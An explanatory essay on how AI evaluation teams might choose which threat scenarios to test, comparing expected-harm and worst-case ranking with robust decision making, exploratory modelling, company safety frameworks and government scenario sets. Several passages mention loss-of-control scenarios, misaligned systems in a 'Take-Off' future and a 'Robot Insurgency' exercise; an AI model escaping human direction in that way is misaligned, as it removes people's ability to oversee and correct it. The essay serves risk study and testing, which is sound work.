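# Choosing which AI threat scenarios to test under deep uncertainty: robust decision making, info-gap theory and decision scaling

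## Why AI threat scenarios are hard to rank without agreed probabilities

AI companies, government institutes and independent groups test AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Most of these tests, called evaluations, start from a threat scenario, which describes how something a model can do could lead to harm. In one scenario, a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. In another, someone with no laboratory training uses a model to produce a pathogen. Testing either one properly can take weeks, because the team has to write realistic tasks, find specialists to judge the answers and run the model many times. People can describe threat scenarios much faster than a team can test them.

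The team therefore needs a testing plan that divides its limited effort among threat scenarios. One way to shorten the list is to specialise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, focused the risk assessment in its *Progress Report* (2025) on loss of control, the class of scenarios in which humans can no longer direct an AI system. A team that specialises must still choose among the scenarios within its class, and a large developer cannot so easily leave the other classes to somebody else. Planners of reservoirs, coastal defences and armed forces have long faced a similar choice, with a fixed budget, many possible futures and experts who disagree about which are likely. The methods they developed are known as decision making under deep uncertainty, and hardly anyone has tried them on AI testing.

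### Ranking by expected harm

The textbook way to rank threat scenarios is to multiply each one's probability by the severity of its harm and test those with the largest products first. Suppose a team puts the chance of the hospital ransom scenario at 10% a year and the damage at $50 million, which gives an expected harm of $5 million a year. If it puts the damage from the amateur's pathogen at $100 billion, the ranking depends on the probability it assigns to that scenario. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the pathogen's expected harm is $100 million a year, 20 times that of the ransom scenario, so the team would test the pathogen first. At 1 in 100,000, it is $1 million, and the team would test the ransom scenario first.

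These figures are invented, but a real team would have trouble producing better ones. It has no series of past AI-assisted epidemics to count, so it has to ask experts. If their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the ranking depends on which expert the team believes.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND on planning over decades, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe an approach they call "predict-then-act", in which analysts predict the consequences of each option, weight them by likelihood and pick the option that does best on average. They grant that this is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. But they argue that the assumptions fail when nobody has a solid basis for the likelihoods, and that polling experts does not solve this problem, because experts consistently underestimate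 how likely they are to be surprised. They add that where many parties have a stake in the result, each can be expected to choose the subjective probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. A biosecurity specialist and a cybersecurity specialist who share one testing budget are in that position, even if both are honest.

If the team gives every scenario the same probability because it doesn't know which is likelier, the results still depend on how it divides the list. On a list of just the ransom and pathogen scenarios, each gets a probability of one half. If someone splits the pathogen scenario into three, one for each kind of pathogen, its combined share rises to three quarters, although nothing about the world has changed. Statisticians have long looked for "uninformative" probabilities of this kind, but Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, a guide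 for decision analysts, notes that most Bayesian statisticians seem to concede that no starting probabilities are free of subjective judgement.

### Ranking by worst case

A team can instead leave probabilities out and rank threat scenarios by how bad they could get. This is appealing largely because the team does not have to defend any estimate of likelihood. The security technologist Bruce Schneier objects in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010) that imagining the worst and then acting as if it were certain covers only half of the cost-benefit analysis. He adds that this reasoning can support any position or its opposite. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but a country that refuses to build one might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. The sociologist Frank Furedi similarly argues in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009) that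 people who base policy on what they do not know end up discounting what they do know.

Another sociologist, Lee Clarke, defends worst-case thinking. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) separates probabilistic thinking, which modern societies tend to equate with reason itself, from possibilistic thinking, which puts consequences ahead of probabilities. A probabilist asks how likely a meltdown at a nuclear plant is, while a possibilist asks what happens if the plant has a serious accident. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, Clarke points out that airline passengers think both ways at once, because they know that a crash is extremely unlikely and also what follows if the aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. Clarke wants the two ways of thinking to balance each other. A later paper, *Possibilistic thinking*, argues in its abstract that large disasters supply no meaningful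 distribution from which to calculate probabilities, but it still takes likelihood into account. This position is milder than ranking by worst case alone and harder to object to, but it does not settle how much weight a team with twelve weeks should give each way of thinking.

Worst-case reasoning also doesn't tell the team where to stop. Hurricane Katrina did less damage than Clarke had expected, because the lake beside New Orleans flooded the city but the Mississippi did not, and Clarke concluded that "worst cases can always be worse." For any threat scenario on a list, a tester can write a worse one by giving the attacker more skill, more copies of the model or a more fragile target. In practice, somebody ends the list by declaring the next version too far-fetched. This is a last-minute judgement of likelihood, and nobody can inspect it because no number is written down. The philosopher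 Sven Ove Hansson, whom Betz cites, holds that drawing the line between the possible and the impossible influences a decision as much as the choice of decision rule does.

### What deep uncertainty is

Both rankings run into trouble under deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues define this as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that connect the main driving forces to outcomes, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the outcomes.

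A car insurer does not know which customers will crash, but it can calculate how many will from millions of past policies. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called such calculable cases "risk" and incalculable ones "uncertainty". Deep uncertainty includes Knight's uncertainty, as well as doubt about how the world works, disputes about what matters, and disagreement between people who are each confident in their views. Two specialists may each have a firm, carefully reasoned probability for the pathogen scenario, one a hundred times the other. Neither is uncertain in Knight's sense, but the team that has to act on their advice is deeply uncertain. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel therefore count both experts' inability to agree on probabilities and doubt about the model's structure as uncertainties that analysts cannot treat probabilistically.

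Disagreement among others need not stop a person deciding alone, who can reasonably follow the strict Bayesian advice to hear everyone out, form their own probability and act on it. But an evaluation team has to justify its plan to managers, regulators and outside critics, who have formed their own probabilities and will give little weight to the team's.

### Two forecasts from 2026

Forecasts of AI progress fit the definition closely. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without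 AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It then asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters'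 median date was 2047.

The two groups forecast different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable. The institute's definition requires skill at the 90th percentile, while the AI Futures Project's requires the skill of top experts. But the institute's definition adds conditions on price and commercial availability, and the question adds a majority vote. The panel also answered months before Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast, which they did chiefly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Even so, the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of top-expert AI before 2028, while the median expert on the institute's panel gives a 25% chance of a system that meets the lower bar for skill by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. The different definitions and half a year of news probably do not explain all of that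 gap.

The forecasts have also been unstable, and events have overtaken even careful ones within weeks or months. Less than three months before the November update, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's own model-based distributions gave a chance of under 4% that by November AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. The project now infers a factor of 1.7 from METR's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert needs. The median answers of experts, superforecasters and the public all fell between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result already in that range, 3 hours and 6 minutes.

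Some of the disagreement is about how to model AI progress and its effects, and polling people about dates would not resolve it. The AI Futures Project's forecast of August 2026 relied partly on extending the trend in task length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a weak point, because people strongly disagree about how far the trend should bend upwards as computing inputs grow, and their answers can lead to vastly different predictions. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters on what would follow if AI systems could automate AI research. Measurements of that ability were improving, but people still disagreed about what the measurements implied. Some expected economically transformative acceleration and others doubted it. An evaluation team can therefore run the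 right test, get a clear result, and still not know how much harm to expect.

A date for superhuman AI is not the probability of a threat scenario, but both depend on how capable models become. The chance that an amateur makes a pathogen with a model's help next year depends on what next year's models can do, and also on attackers, safeguards and laboratory supplies, all of which are uncertain. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, conclude that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict the capabilities of AI systems or the harms that follow, and they describe AI regulation as a case of deep uncertainty. Ranking scenarios also depends on values. A forecasting panel cannot settle whether one rare mass-casualty attack matters more than a steady run of hospital break-ins. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty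 and the Great Acceleration*, warns that expert advice in the form of predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in such conditions.

### Four rules for choosing a plan

The team finally chooses a plan, which may divide its weeks among several threat scenarios. Decision theorists have several rules for comparing plans, and an invented example shows how they differ. A team has twelve weeks and the two scenarios introduced earlier, ransom and pathogen. It considers two futures. In the "cyber future", models help intruders a great deal and amateur biologists very little, and in the "bio future" the reverse is true. The losses below, in arbitrary units, represent the harm that occurs because the team did not find the danger in time.

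| Testing plan | Loss in the cyber future | Loss in the bio future | Worst-case loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve weeks on ransom | 10 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Twelve weeks on pathogen | 40 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Six weeks on each | 20 | 70 | 70 | 20 |

*Expected loss* is the average of a plan's losses over all futures, weighted by each future's probability. If the bio future has a 10% chance, the three plans have expected losses of 19, 41 and 25, and the ransom plan has the lowest. At 60%, the expected losses are 64, 46 and 50, and the pathogen plan has the lowest.

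*Worst-case loss* is the largest loss a plan suffers in any future. By this rule the team puts all twelve weeks into the pathogen.

A plan's *regret* in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best available plan in that future. If L(p, f) is the loss of plan p in future f, the regret is L(p, f) minus the smallest L(q, f) among all plans q. A team that wants to minimize its largest regret splits the weeks evenly.

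*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any plan that is good enough. If the team counts any loss above 75 as failure, the pathogen plan and the even split both pass, but the ransom plan fails in the bio future.

The same six losses can therefore support any of the three plans, depending on the rule and, for expected loss, on the probability. The statistician L. J. Savage proposed minimising the largest regret, which looks like an attractive compromise here. Drawing on his work, Lempert and colleagues note that this rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters, a long-standing criticism of worst-case ranking as well.

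### Looking for failure first

Methods built for deep uncertainty take a middle course between the two rankings by starting with a plan, running it through many possible futures and searching for the conditions under which it fails. Lempert and colleagues compare this to trying to falsify the hypothesis that a plan performs well whatever happens, with a computer searching for a plausible future in which it does not. Analysts consider likelihood only afterwards, if at all, when the question is much narrower. In the table, the ransom plan has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of the bio future is below 25%. Experts who put that chance at 30% and 60% disagree by a factor of two, but both should reject the ransom plan. A third expert who says 5% would prefer the ransom plan, but would know that the choice rests on the chance being below 25% and that this is the belief to defend. RAND's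 robust decision making follows this approach in a repeated cycle of proposing, stress-testing and improving plans, and related methods differ mainly in where they start and how late they introduce probabilities. All of them depend on the range of futures that analysts include. Lempert and colleagues regard too narrow a range as the most dangerous error in their own approach, and advise including some futures that may prove impossible rather than leaving out one that could matter.

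## How AI developers, evaluators and governments choose scenarios now

Organisations narrow the range of AI threat scenarios long before anyone compares testing plans. A company decides which kinds of harm to track, a risk modeller picks a few attacks to study in detail, and a government office writes five scenarios for 2030. Later stress tests cannot find failures in the possibilities these choices exclude.

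### Company safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which catastrophic risks they track, which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards and what those safeguards are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%.

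Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four risk domains, drawn from cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A domain is much wider than a threat scenario. Cyber offence, for example, includes both the hospital ransom and an attack on the power grid. Most companies do not explain why they left a domain out. OpenAI and Meta list conditions that a risk must meet before they track it, such as being plausible, measurable and severe, but do not say which condition the excluded risks fail. Cohere says it leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because studies of their likelihood are methodologically immature, which at least gives outsiders a reason they can dispute. But under deep uncertainty the evidence on likelihood is nearly always immature, and a team could just as well treat that as a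 reason to test.

Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or the steps that lead to harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network and holds it to ransom without human help. According to Meta, an AI system could do this if it solved complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional, so testers know what to measure. xAI breaks the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company publishes probability or severity scores for its threat scenarios, although Cohere rates broad kinds of harm from low to very high. All twelve companies score 10% or less on whether they have a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

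These scores measure companies' public commitments, and a company may have a long internal list of rejected scenarios. The assessors wrote the study at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk modelling, and companies score higher for such modelling on some of the criteria. The assessors scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act, puts some pressure on companies to be more systematic. Signatories commit to supplying the EU's AI Office with a "state-of-the-art" framework and to modelling the risks with state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the Code does not define those methods and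 that specialists do not agree on what they are. METR has written a template for a framework under the Code, with example risk scenarios that developers can adapt, but the Code does not prescribe its wording. Companies that sign must therefore still decide for themselves which attackers, targets and methods to put in their threat scenarios.

### Sorting attacks by actor, target and vector

SaferAI has published a much more explicit procedure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe six steps for turning a range of possible attacks into a risk estimate, such as the probability that cyberattacks cause more than a given sum in damage in a year. The first step is to choose the scenarios. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, but believe it also suits the other domains that the Code covers.

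They begin by splitting the field in three ways:

- The *actor* carries out the attack. They use a RAND scale with five levels, from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states.
- The *target* suffers the harm. They use official American and British lists of critical infrastructure, which include healthcare and finance.
- The *vector* is the type of attack. They start from an analysis of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI.

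Combining the three lists gives 560 possibilities, which they then narrow down. First they use the historical record to keep combinations that have been common and are typical of the actor, adding a few novel elements for variety. Next they remove combinations that are uncommon or unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. Finally they consider how a model might help, whether by giving attackers skills they lacked, letting them attack more often, or making an attack possible for the first time. Cybersecurity experts check the choices throughout.

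The pruning has to be severe because the later steps take so long. For each remaining scenario, experts estimate how many actors would attempt the attack, how often each would try in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage a successful attack would do. They do this first for attackers without AI, then for attackers with models at about five levels of capability. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so a single group would need more than 46 years to work through all 560 at that pace.

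The finished models can also direct testing. Murray and colleagues suggest finding the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk estimate, then running experiments to reduce that uncertainty. This helps divide effort within the scenarios that were kept, but gives no information about those that were dropped.

The method tends to screen out scenarios with no precedent. Murray and colleagues mention one in which an AI agent attacks self-driving cars with an AI worm, a program that spreads by itself. This scenario may never be among the 560, because the RAND scale ranks human hackers and the list of vectors includes only those used in past incidents. If somebody adds it by hand, its lack of precedent counts against it, and the plausibility check removes uncommon combinations. Only the last consideration, whether a model makes a new attack possible, favours keeping it.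 The method has no rule for weighing novelty against a lack of precedent, so the outcome depends on who takes part in the decision.

Murray and colleagues admit this bias towards historically common scenarios, but think it may be justified over the next twelve months because novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. They may be right, but this is itself an estimate of likelihood, made before the method is applied, about the scenarios with the least evidence. The same difficulty would apply to the amateur's pathogen. Murray and colleagues add that their figures probably understate the total where rare, extreme events account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

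Company frameworks may have the opposite bias. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared developers' published cyber thresholds and concluded that they focus too heavily on novel capabilities. In January 2026 they still considered Meta's scenario of a fully automated break-in a low-probability event. They worried that companies watching for such attacks would miss gradual changes in ordinary ones, which could also tip the balance between attackers and defenders. Selecting scenarios by historical frequency is likely to miss an unprecedented attack, while selecting by severity may miss a steady rise in phishing. Ranking by expected harm and ranking by worst case have much the same weaknesses, but here they take effect before any ranking begins.

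### Bayesian networks

In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose relying less on getting each threat scenario right at the outset. They would break the scenarios into smaller variables and connect them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from an influence to what it affects. In a network for AI-assisted phishing, one node might be the quality of the messages a model writes and another the strength of email filters, with arrows from both to the chance that a victim responds. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. When a new test shows that a model writes better messages, software recalculates the probabilities throughout the network, including the chance of crossing a level of risk that society would find intolerable.

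Analysts can also assume that the harm has occurred and ask which causes were most likely. Or they can vary one input at a time to find the capability whose unexpected advance would raise the risk most, which would be useful for a testing team to know.

A network also handles unprecedented events better than historical pruning does, because analysts can include a catastrophe that has never happened, provided they write down what would need to be true for it to happen. The probability tables are hard to fill in, however. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, so many of these probabilities have to come from experts. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that experts often disagree about how serious the threats are.

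They recommend combining the experts' answers into a single probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. This is standard practice, but it can hide the disagreement that made the problem hard. The two earlier estimates for the pathogen scenario were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Their simple average is about 1 in 2,000, which gives an expected harm of roughly $50 million a year, ten times that of the ransom scenario. The pathogen scenario therefore ranks first, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell that one of the two experts ranked it below the ransom scenario. Murray and colleagues preserve more of the spread by drawing all the values in each run of their simulation from one expert. They then mix the runs in equal proportions, so the final distribution still treats every expert as equally likely to be right.

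The workshop paper compares the scenario method with the network method, and developers of both helped write it. Its most important finding for a testing team is that any selected set of scenarios captures only part of the risk, so the total risk calculated from that set is probably a lower bound. A company can use a lower bound to help compare two safeguards, but not to show that a model is safe enough to release. Jackson and colleagues found no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, but people who model risks from biological weapons or loss of control have no equivalent, so they would struggle even to list the vectors.

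The workshop participants mostly agreed that the field will need several models with different assumptions. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, and that agreement may matter more to a decision than the accuracy of either figure. Where the models differ, analysts learn which assumptions matter most. The reasoning is similar to that behind exploratory modeling, in which analysts run a model many times under different assumptions without treating any run as a prediction. But to combine the models, the paper mainly suggests averaging them, as weather forecasters do, with more weight on those that predict better. That weighting depends on checking predictions against what happened, which nobody can yet do for catastrophic harm from AI.

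### Scenarios written for policymakers

Governments and research institutes also write scenarios that describe the state of the world, including how far AI has advanced and who controls it, rather than a single path to harm. Each of these scenarios is closer to what modellers of deep uncertainty call a future, with one value chosen for every uncertain factor and a story written around the result.

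The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and accelerates in "Take-Off", where misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office built its original set in 2023 from five "critical uncertainties", each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts checked the outcomes against each other and removed incoherent or implausible combinations until 13 remained. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses broadly the same method with six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

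The Government Office for Science intends its scenarios for stress-testing policy, and expects departments to work out what each scenario implies for their own area. It did not assess how likely the scenarios are, and it left out any action by the UK government so that officials can test different policies against the same background. It lists as one limitation the assumption that more capable AI will generally lead to wider adoption, which might be false if access is restricted or the public does not trust the technology.

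The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method for *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). Its staff cut 25 factors to nine, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. They discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten narratives, and revised these with a panel of 20 experts into five core scenarios with alternative endings. In the first draft, an arms race between the United States and China ended in open conflict. After objections from the panel, the centre added an ending in which the rivalry continues. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

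The centre is unusually open about what it left out. It omitted futures in which powerful models are freely available to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. That choice is reasonable for a publication, but it weakens a test of a plan, because a plan can also fail by spending its effort on a harm that never comes. Another rule excludes any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while the American lead over China is under a year, unless there is an international agreement. These two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but a Chinese developer with a year's lead would satisfy both, and the rule excludes that case too. Because the centre published its rules, a reader can find such gaps and restore the missing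 cases.

In RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, participants role-play a response to a written scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical two-hour session, in which participants play a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. The exercises are meant to prepare decision-makers rather than to predict. Girven, who helps lead them, reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since reported running hundreds of simulations.

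*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of one scenario with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' recommendations depended on a few judgements, including whether AI merely amplifies biological threats or changes their nature. Because all ten groups faced the same crisis, the runs don't show how a plan would fare in a different one.

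### What a handful of written scenarios can show

A single written scenario can expose a weak testing plan. If the plan fails in a future that its designers accept as plausible, they have a reason to change it, whatever the probability of that future. Written scenarios work well for this because people can follow them and argue about them. The RAND exercises can also suggest what to test. If officials' choices depend on whether AI changes the nature of biological threats, then an evaluation of how much models help amateurs could change what governments do.

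Passing all the scenarios in a set is much weaker evidence. The UK office scores its six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and its five narratives describe five of them. Many of the others are incoherent or differ only slightly, but some omissions matter. "Open Frontier" combines widely available models with slow progress, while "Take-Off" combines the fastest progress with US control of access. None of the five combines the fastest progress with freely available frontier models. A testing plan could pass in every narrative and still fail in that future, where the amateur's pathogen would be especially worrying.

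A small set of scenarios can also become outdated quickly. In "Take-Off", published in June 2026, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. By November, the AI Futures Project was giving roughly even odds of a similar milestone before 2028. A plan that relies on having until 2029 would succeed in "Take-Off", the most extreme scenario in the set, but fail if the milestone came before 2028.

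A few scenarios also can't show where a plan begins to fail. In the earlier example, putting all twelve weeks into the ransom scenario led to a loss of 10 in the cyber future and 100 in the bio future, with a failure threshold of 75. If the loss rises in a straight line as conditions shift gradually from the cyber future to the bio future, the plan fails 72% of the way across. If most of the increase comes early, it might fail a fifth of the way across. Both curves fit the two futures in the table equally well. The team has to test futures in between to tell them apart, which requires a model it can run many times.

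## Framing the choice and building a model to explore

Robust decision making begins with writing down what goes into a model and what comes out, which a team has to do before it can run the model many times. RAND's analysts sort this information into four lists, labelled X, L, R and M. RAND's study of the next hundred years used the lists to organise an old debate over whether economic growth will ruin the environment.

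### What goes under each letter

The policy levers (L) are the actions decision-makers can take. In the RAND study, the only lever at first was a tax that pushed the economy to pollute less per unit of output, and the analysts later added near-term emissions targets. A testing team's main lever is the number of weeks it spends on each threat scenario. It may have others, such as hiring outside specialists.

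The exogenous uncertainties (X) are factors that the decision-makers do not control but that may determine whether their plan works. To find them, the RAND analysts read what the opposing camps had written and picked out the assumptions behind each camp's advice, some of them unstated. One of the main disagreements was whether cleaner technology would spread faster than the economy grew. Similarly, an evaluation team could ask its biosecurity expert what would have to be true for the pathogen scenario to deserve most of the testing weeks, and ask its cybersecurity expert the same about the ransom scenario. The RAND list also covers how well future decision-makers will notice warning signs and respond to them. For testers, the equivalent is whether managers act on a bad result, because weeks of testing prevent very little if they don't.

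The relationships (R) are the rules that turn a choice of levers and a set of values for the uncertainties into outcomes. Analysts usually write them as computer code.

The measures (M) are the standards by which people judge the outcomes. The RAND study tracked income per head, longevity and environmental quality, and it let their weights differ between rich and poor countries, because the parties disagreed about what a good century would look like as well as what would happen. A testing team that counts all harm in dollars has to put a dollar value on each death. If critics reject that value, the team can report deaths and financial losses separately.

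A measure also needs a failure threshold. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California, set one. The agency counted its long-range plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate.

Whether a factor is an uncertainty or a lever depends on who is deciding. The release date of a new model is an uncertainty for the evaluators, who have to finish before it, but a lever for the company's chief executive. A team that argues about this early may find that someone else controls a factor it had assumed nobody could change.

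Language models can now help with the first draft. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant plain-language descriptions of two planning problems, one about pollution in a lake and one about a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. They asked it to identify the levers, uncertainties, relationships and objectives, suggest how other interested parties might see each problem, and write the model in Python. It produced acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction. The lake problem is a standard exercise with public code, so the electricity problem is the better test. Both descriptions, however, contained enough information to identify every component, whereas a team deciding which AI dangers to look for would start with much less.

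### A team with ten weeks

Suppose a team has ten weeks for testing and two threat scenarios. Scenario A is familiar, like the hospital ransom, and the team has a fair idea of how much harm it would do and how quickly testing would uncover the danger. Scenario B is unfamiliar, like the amateur's pathogen, and the team knows neither. The example and all its numbers are invented.

The levers are wA and wB, the weeks the team spends on scenarios A and B. The team compares three plans: A-heavy (8 weeks on A and 2 on B), even (5 and 5) and B-heavy (2 and 8).

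Two quantities are uncertain. The first, b, is the harm B does if the team misses it completely. The second, h, is the number of weeks of testing needed to halve the harm from B that the team misses. Eight weeks of testing leave less than half a percent of the harm if h is 1, but half of it if h is 8.

One formula supplies the relationships:

Loss = 24 × 2^(−wA/2) + b × 2^(−wB/h)

The first term is the harm that remains from A, which starts at 24 and halves with every two weeks of testing. The second term works the same way for B, with b and h in place of the known numbers. Halving is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, since testing finds the obvious problems in the first weeks and fewer problems later.

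The measure is loss, in arbitrary units, and the failure threshold is 20. Scenario A, the familiar one, causes a loss of 24 on its own if nobody tests it, so the team has to test it to stay below the threshold.

The team lets b be 10, 20, 40 or 80 and h be 1, 2, 4 or 8. Each pair of values is one future, so there are 16. In the future where b is 40 and h is 4, the calculation runs as follows.

| Plan | Harm left from A | Harm left from B | Loss |
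|---|---|---|---|
| A-heavy (8 and 2) | 24 × 2^(−4) = 1.50 | 40 × 2^(−0.5) = 28.28 | 29.8 |
| Even (5 and 5) | 24 × 2^(−2.5) = 4.24 | 40 × 2^(−1.25) = 16.82 | 21.1 |
| B-heavy (2 and 8) | 24 × 2^(−1) = 12.00 | 40 × 2^(−2) = 10.00 | 22.0 |

The even plan loses least in this future, but all three plans fail.

### Models that predict and models that explore

Nobody can check this formula against a record of missed dangers, and a real team's formula would not be much easier to check. In the early 1990s, Steven Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, worked out what such models are good for. Lempert and Popper recall that they and Bankes came to deep uncertainty through different problems. Lempert was working on climate change, Popper was working on the move of eastern Europe's communist countries to market economies, and Bankes wanted to know how imperfect models could help an army prepare for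 the next war instead of the last one.

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) tells a cautionary tale about a combat simulation. The best military experts design it and include every detail that might matter, until it has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Setting up a run takes so long that analysts can do only a few. Critics then find cases in which a tiny change in an input reverses the result. The project fails because the model is too large and complex, and work on a successor begins at once.

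Bankes points out that some very large programs, such as digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions, have worked extremely well, so size was not the underlying fault. Engineers can compare those programs' predictions with experiments, but nobody can run experiments to check a model of combat in a world war. When experiments cannot settle whether a model is correct, adding detail makes it look more realistic without making its predictions more trustworthy.

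His article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) separates two uses of models that people often confuse. In the first, analysts combine what they know into a single model and use it to predict how a system will behave. In the second, exploratory modeling, they run computational experiments to help them reason about a system they cannot predict. The table above shows that the even plan loses least if b is 40, h is 4 and the formula holds, but it does not show that the even plan is best.

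Bankes thinks partial checks on a model are worth making, but he puts a model that still has large uncertainty after them in a different class from one that repeatedly makes correct detailed predictions. For example, an AI evaluation team can measure whether an AI system solves a given hacking task, which reduces the uncertainty in one input to its model of the threat. The team still cannot observe in advance how many attackers would use the system or how much harm they would do.

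An unvalidated model can still support some conclusions. One plausible run, like a written scenario, can refute a general claim, such as the claim that an even split is always safe. A result that holds in every plausible model is stronger still, but analysts can never run them all.

*Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) describes another legitimate use, the *a fortiori* argument, which relies on a model being wrong in a known direction. JANUS, a simulation of ground combat, overstated how well new weapons would perform because it assumed they worked as advertised. If a new weapon did badly even in JANUS, it would do worse in battle, so analysts could use the simulation to reject a weapon but not to show that one was worth buying.

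The testing formula is also optimistic. It assumes that every week spent on B finds something, but a team facing an unfamiliar scenario may need two weeks just to write the tasks and find specialists. With that delay added, the losses in the same future rise to 41.5 for A-heavy, 28.0 for even and 26.1 for B-heavy. Plans that failed under the optimistic formula fail by more, so the team can reject them with some confidence, but a plan that passes might still fail in practice.

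This argument depends on knowing which way the model errs. If tools built for A also speed up the work on B, the formula understates how well a plan would do, and a plan that fails in the model might do well enough in practice. Hodges admits that analysts often have to judge the direction of error by common sense, and that this gets harder as models grow more complicated, because nobody can see how the parts interact.

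The two-week delay also changes which plan loses least, from the even plan to the B-heavy one, even though b and h stay the same. Analysts call doubt about the values of inputs parametric uncertainty and doubt about the form of the relationships structural uncertainty. Structural uncertainty is harder to explore automatically, because a computer can easily try a thousand values of b, but a person has to think of the delay. Bankes recommends several small models, each designed to answer a specific question, rather than one large model meant to answer everything. Analysts begin with crude models and add detail only where it affects the answer. This could save a lot of work in AI testing, where the risk models that Murray and colleagues build can take up to a month per scenario. A crude model might first show which scenarios are worth that time.

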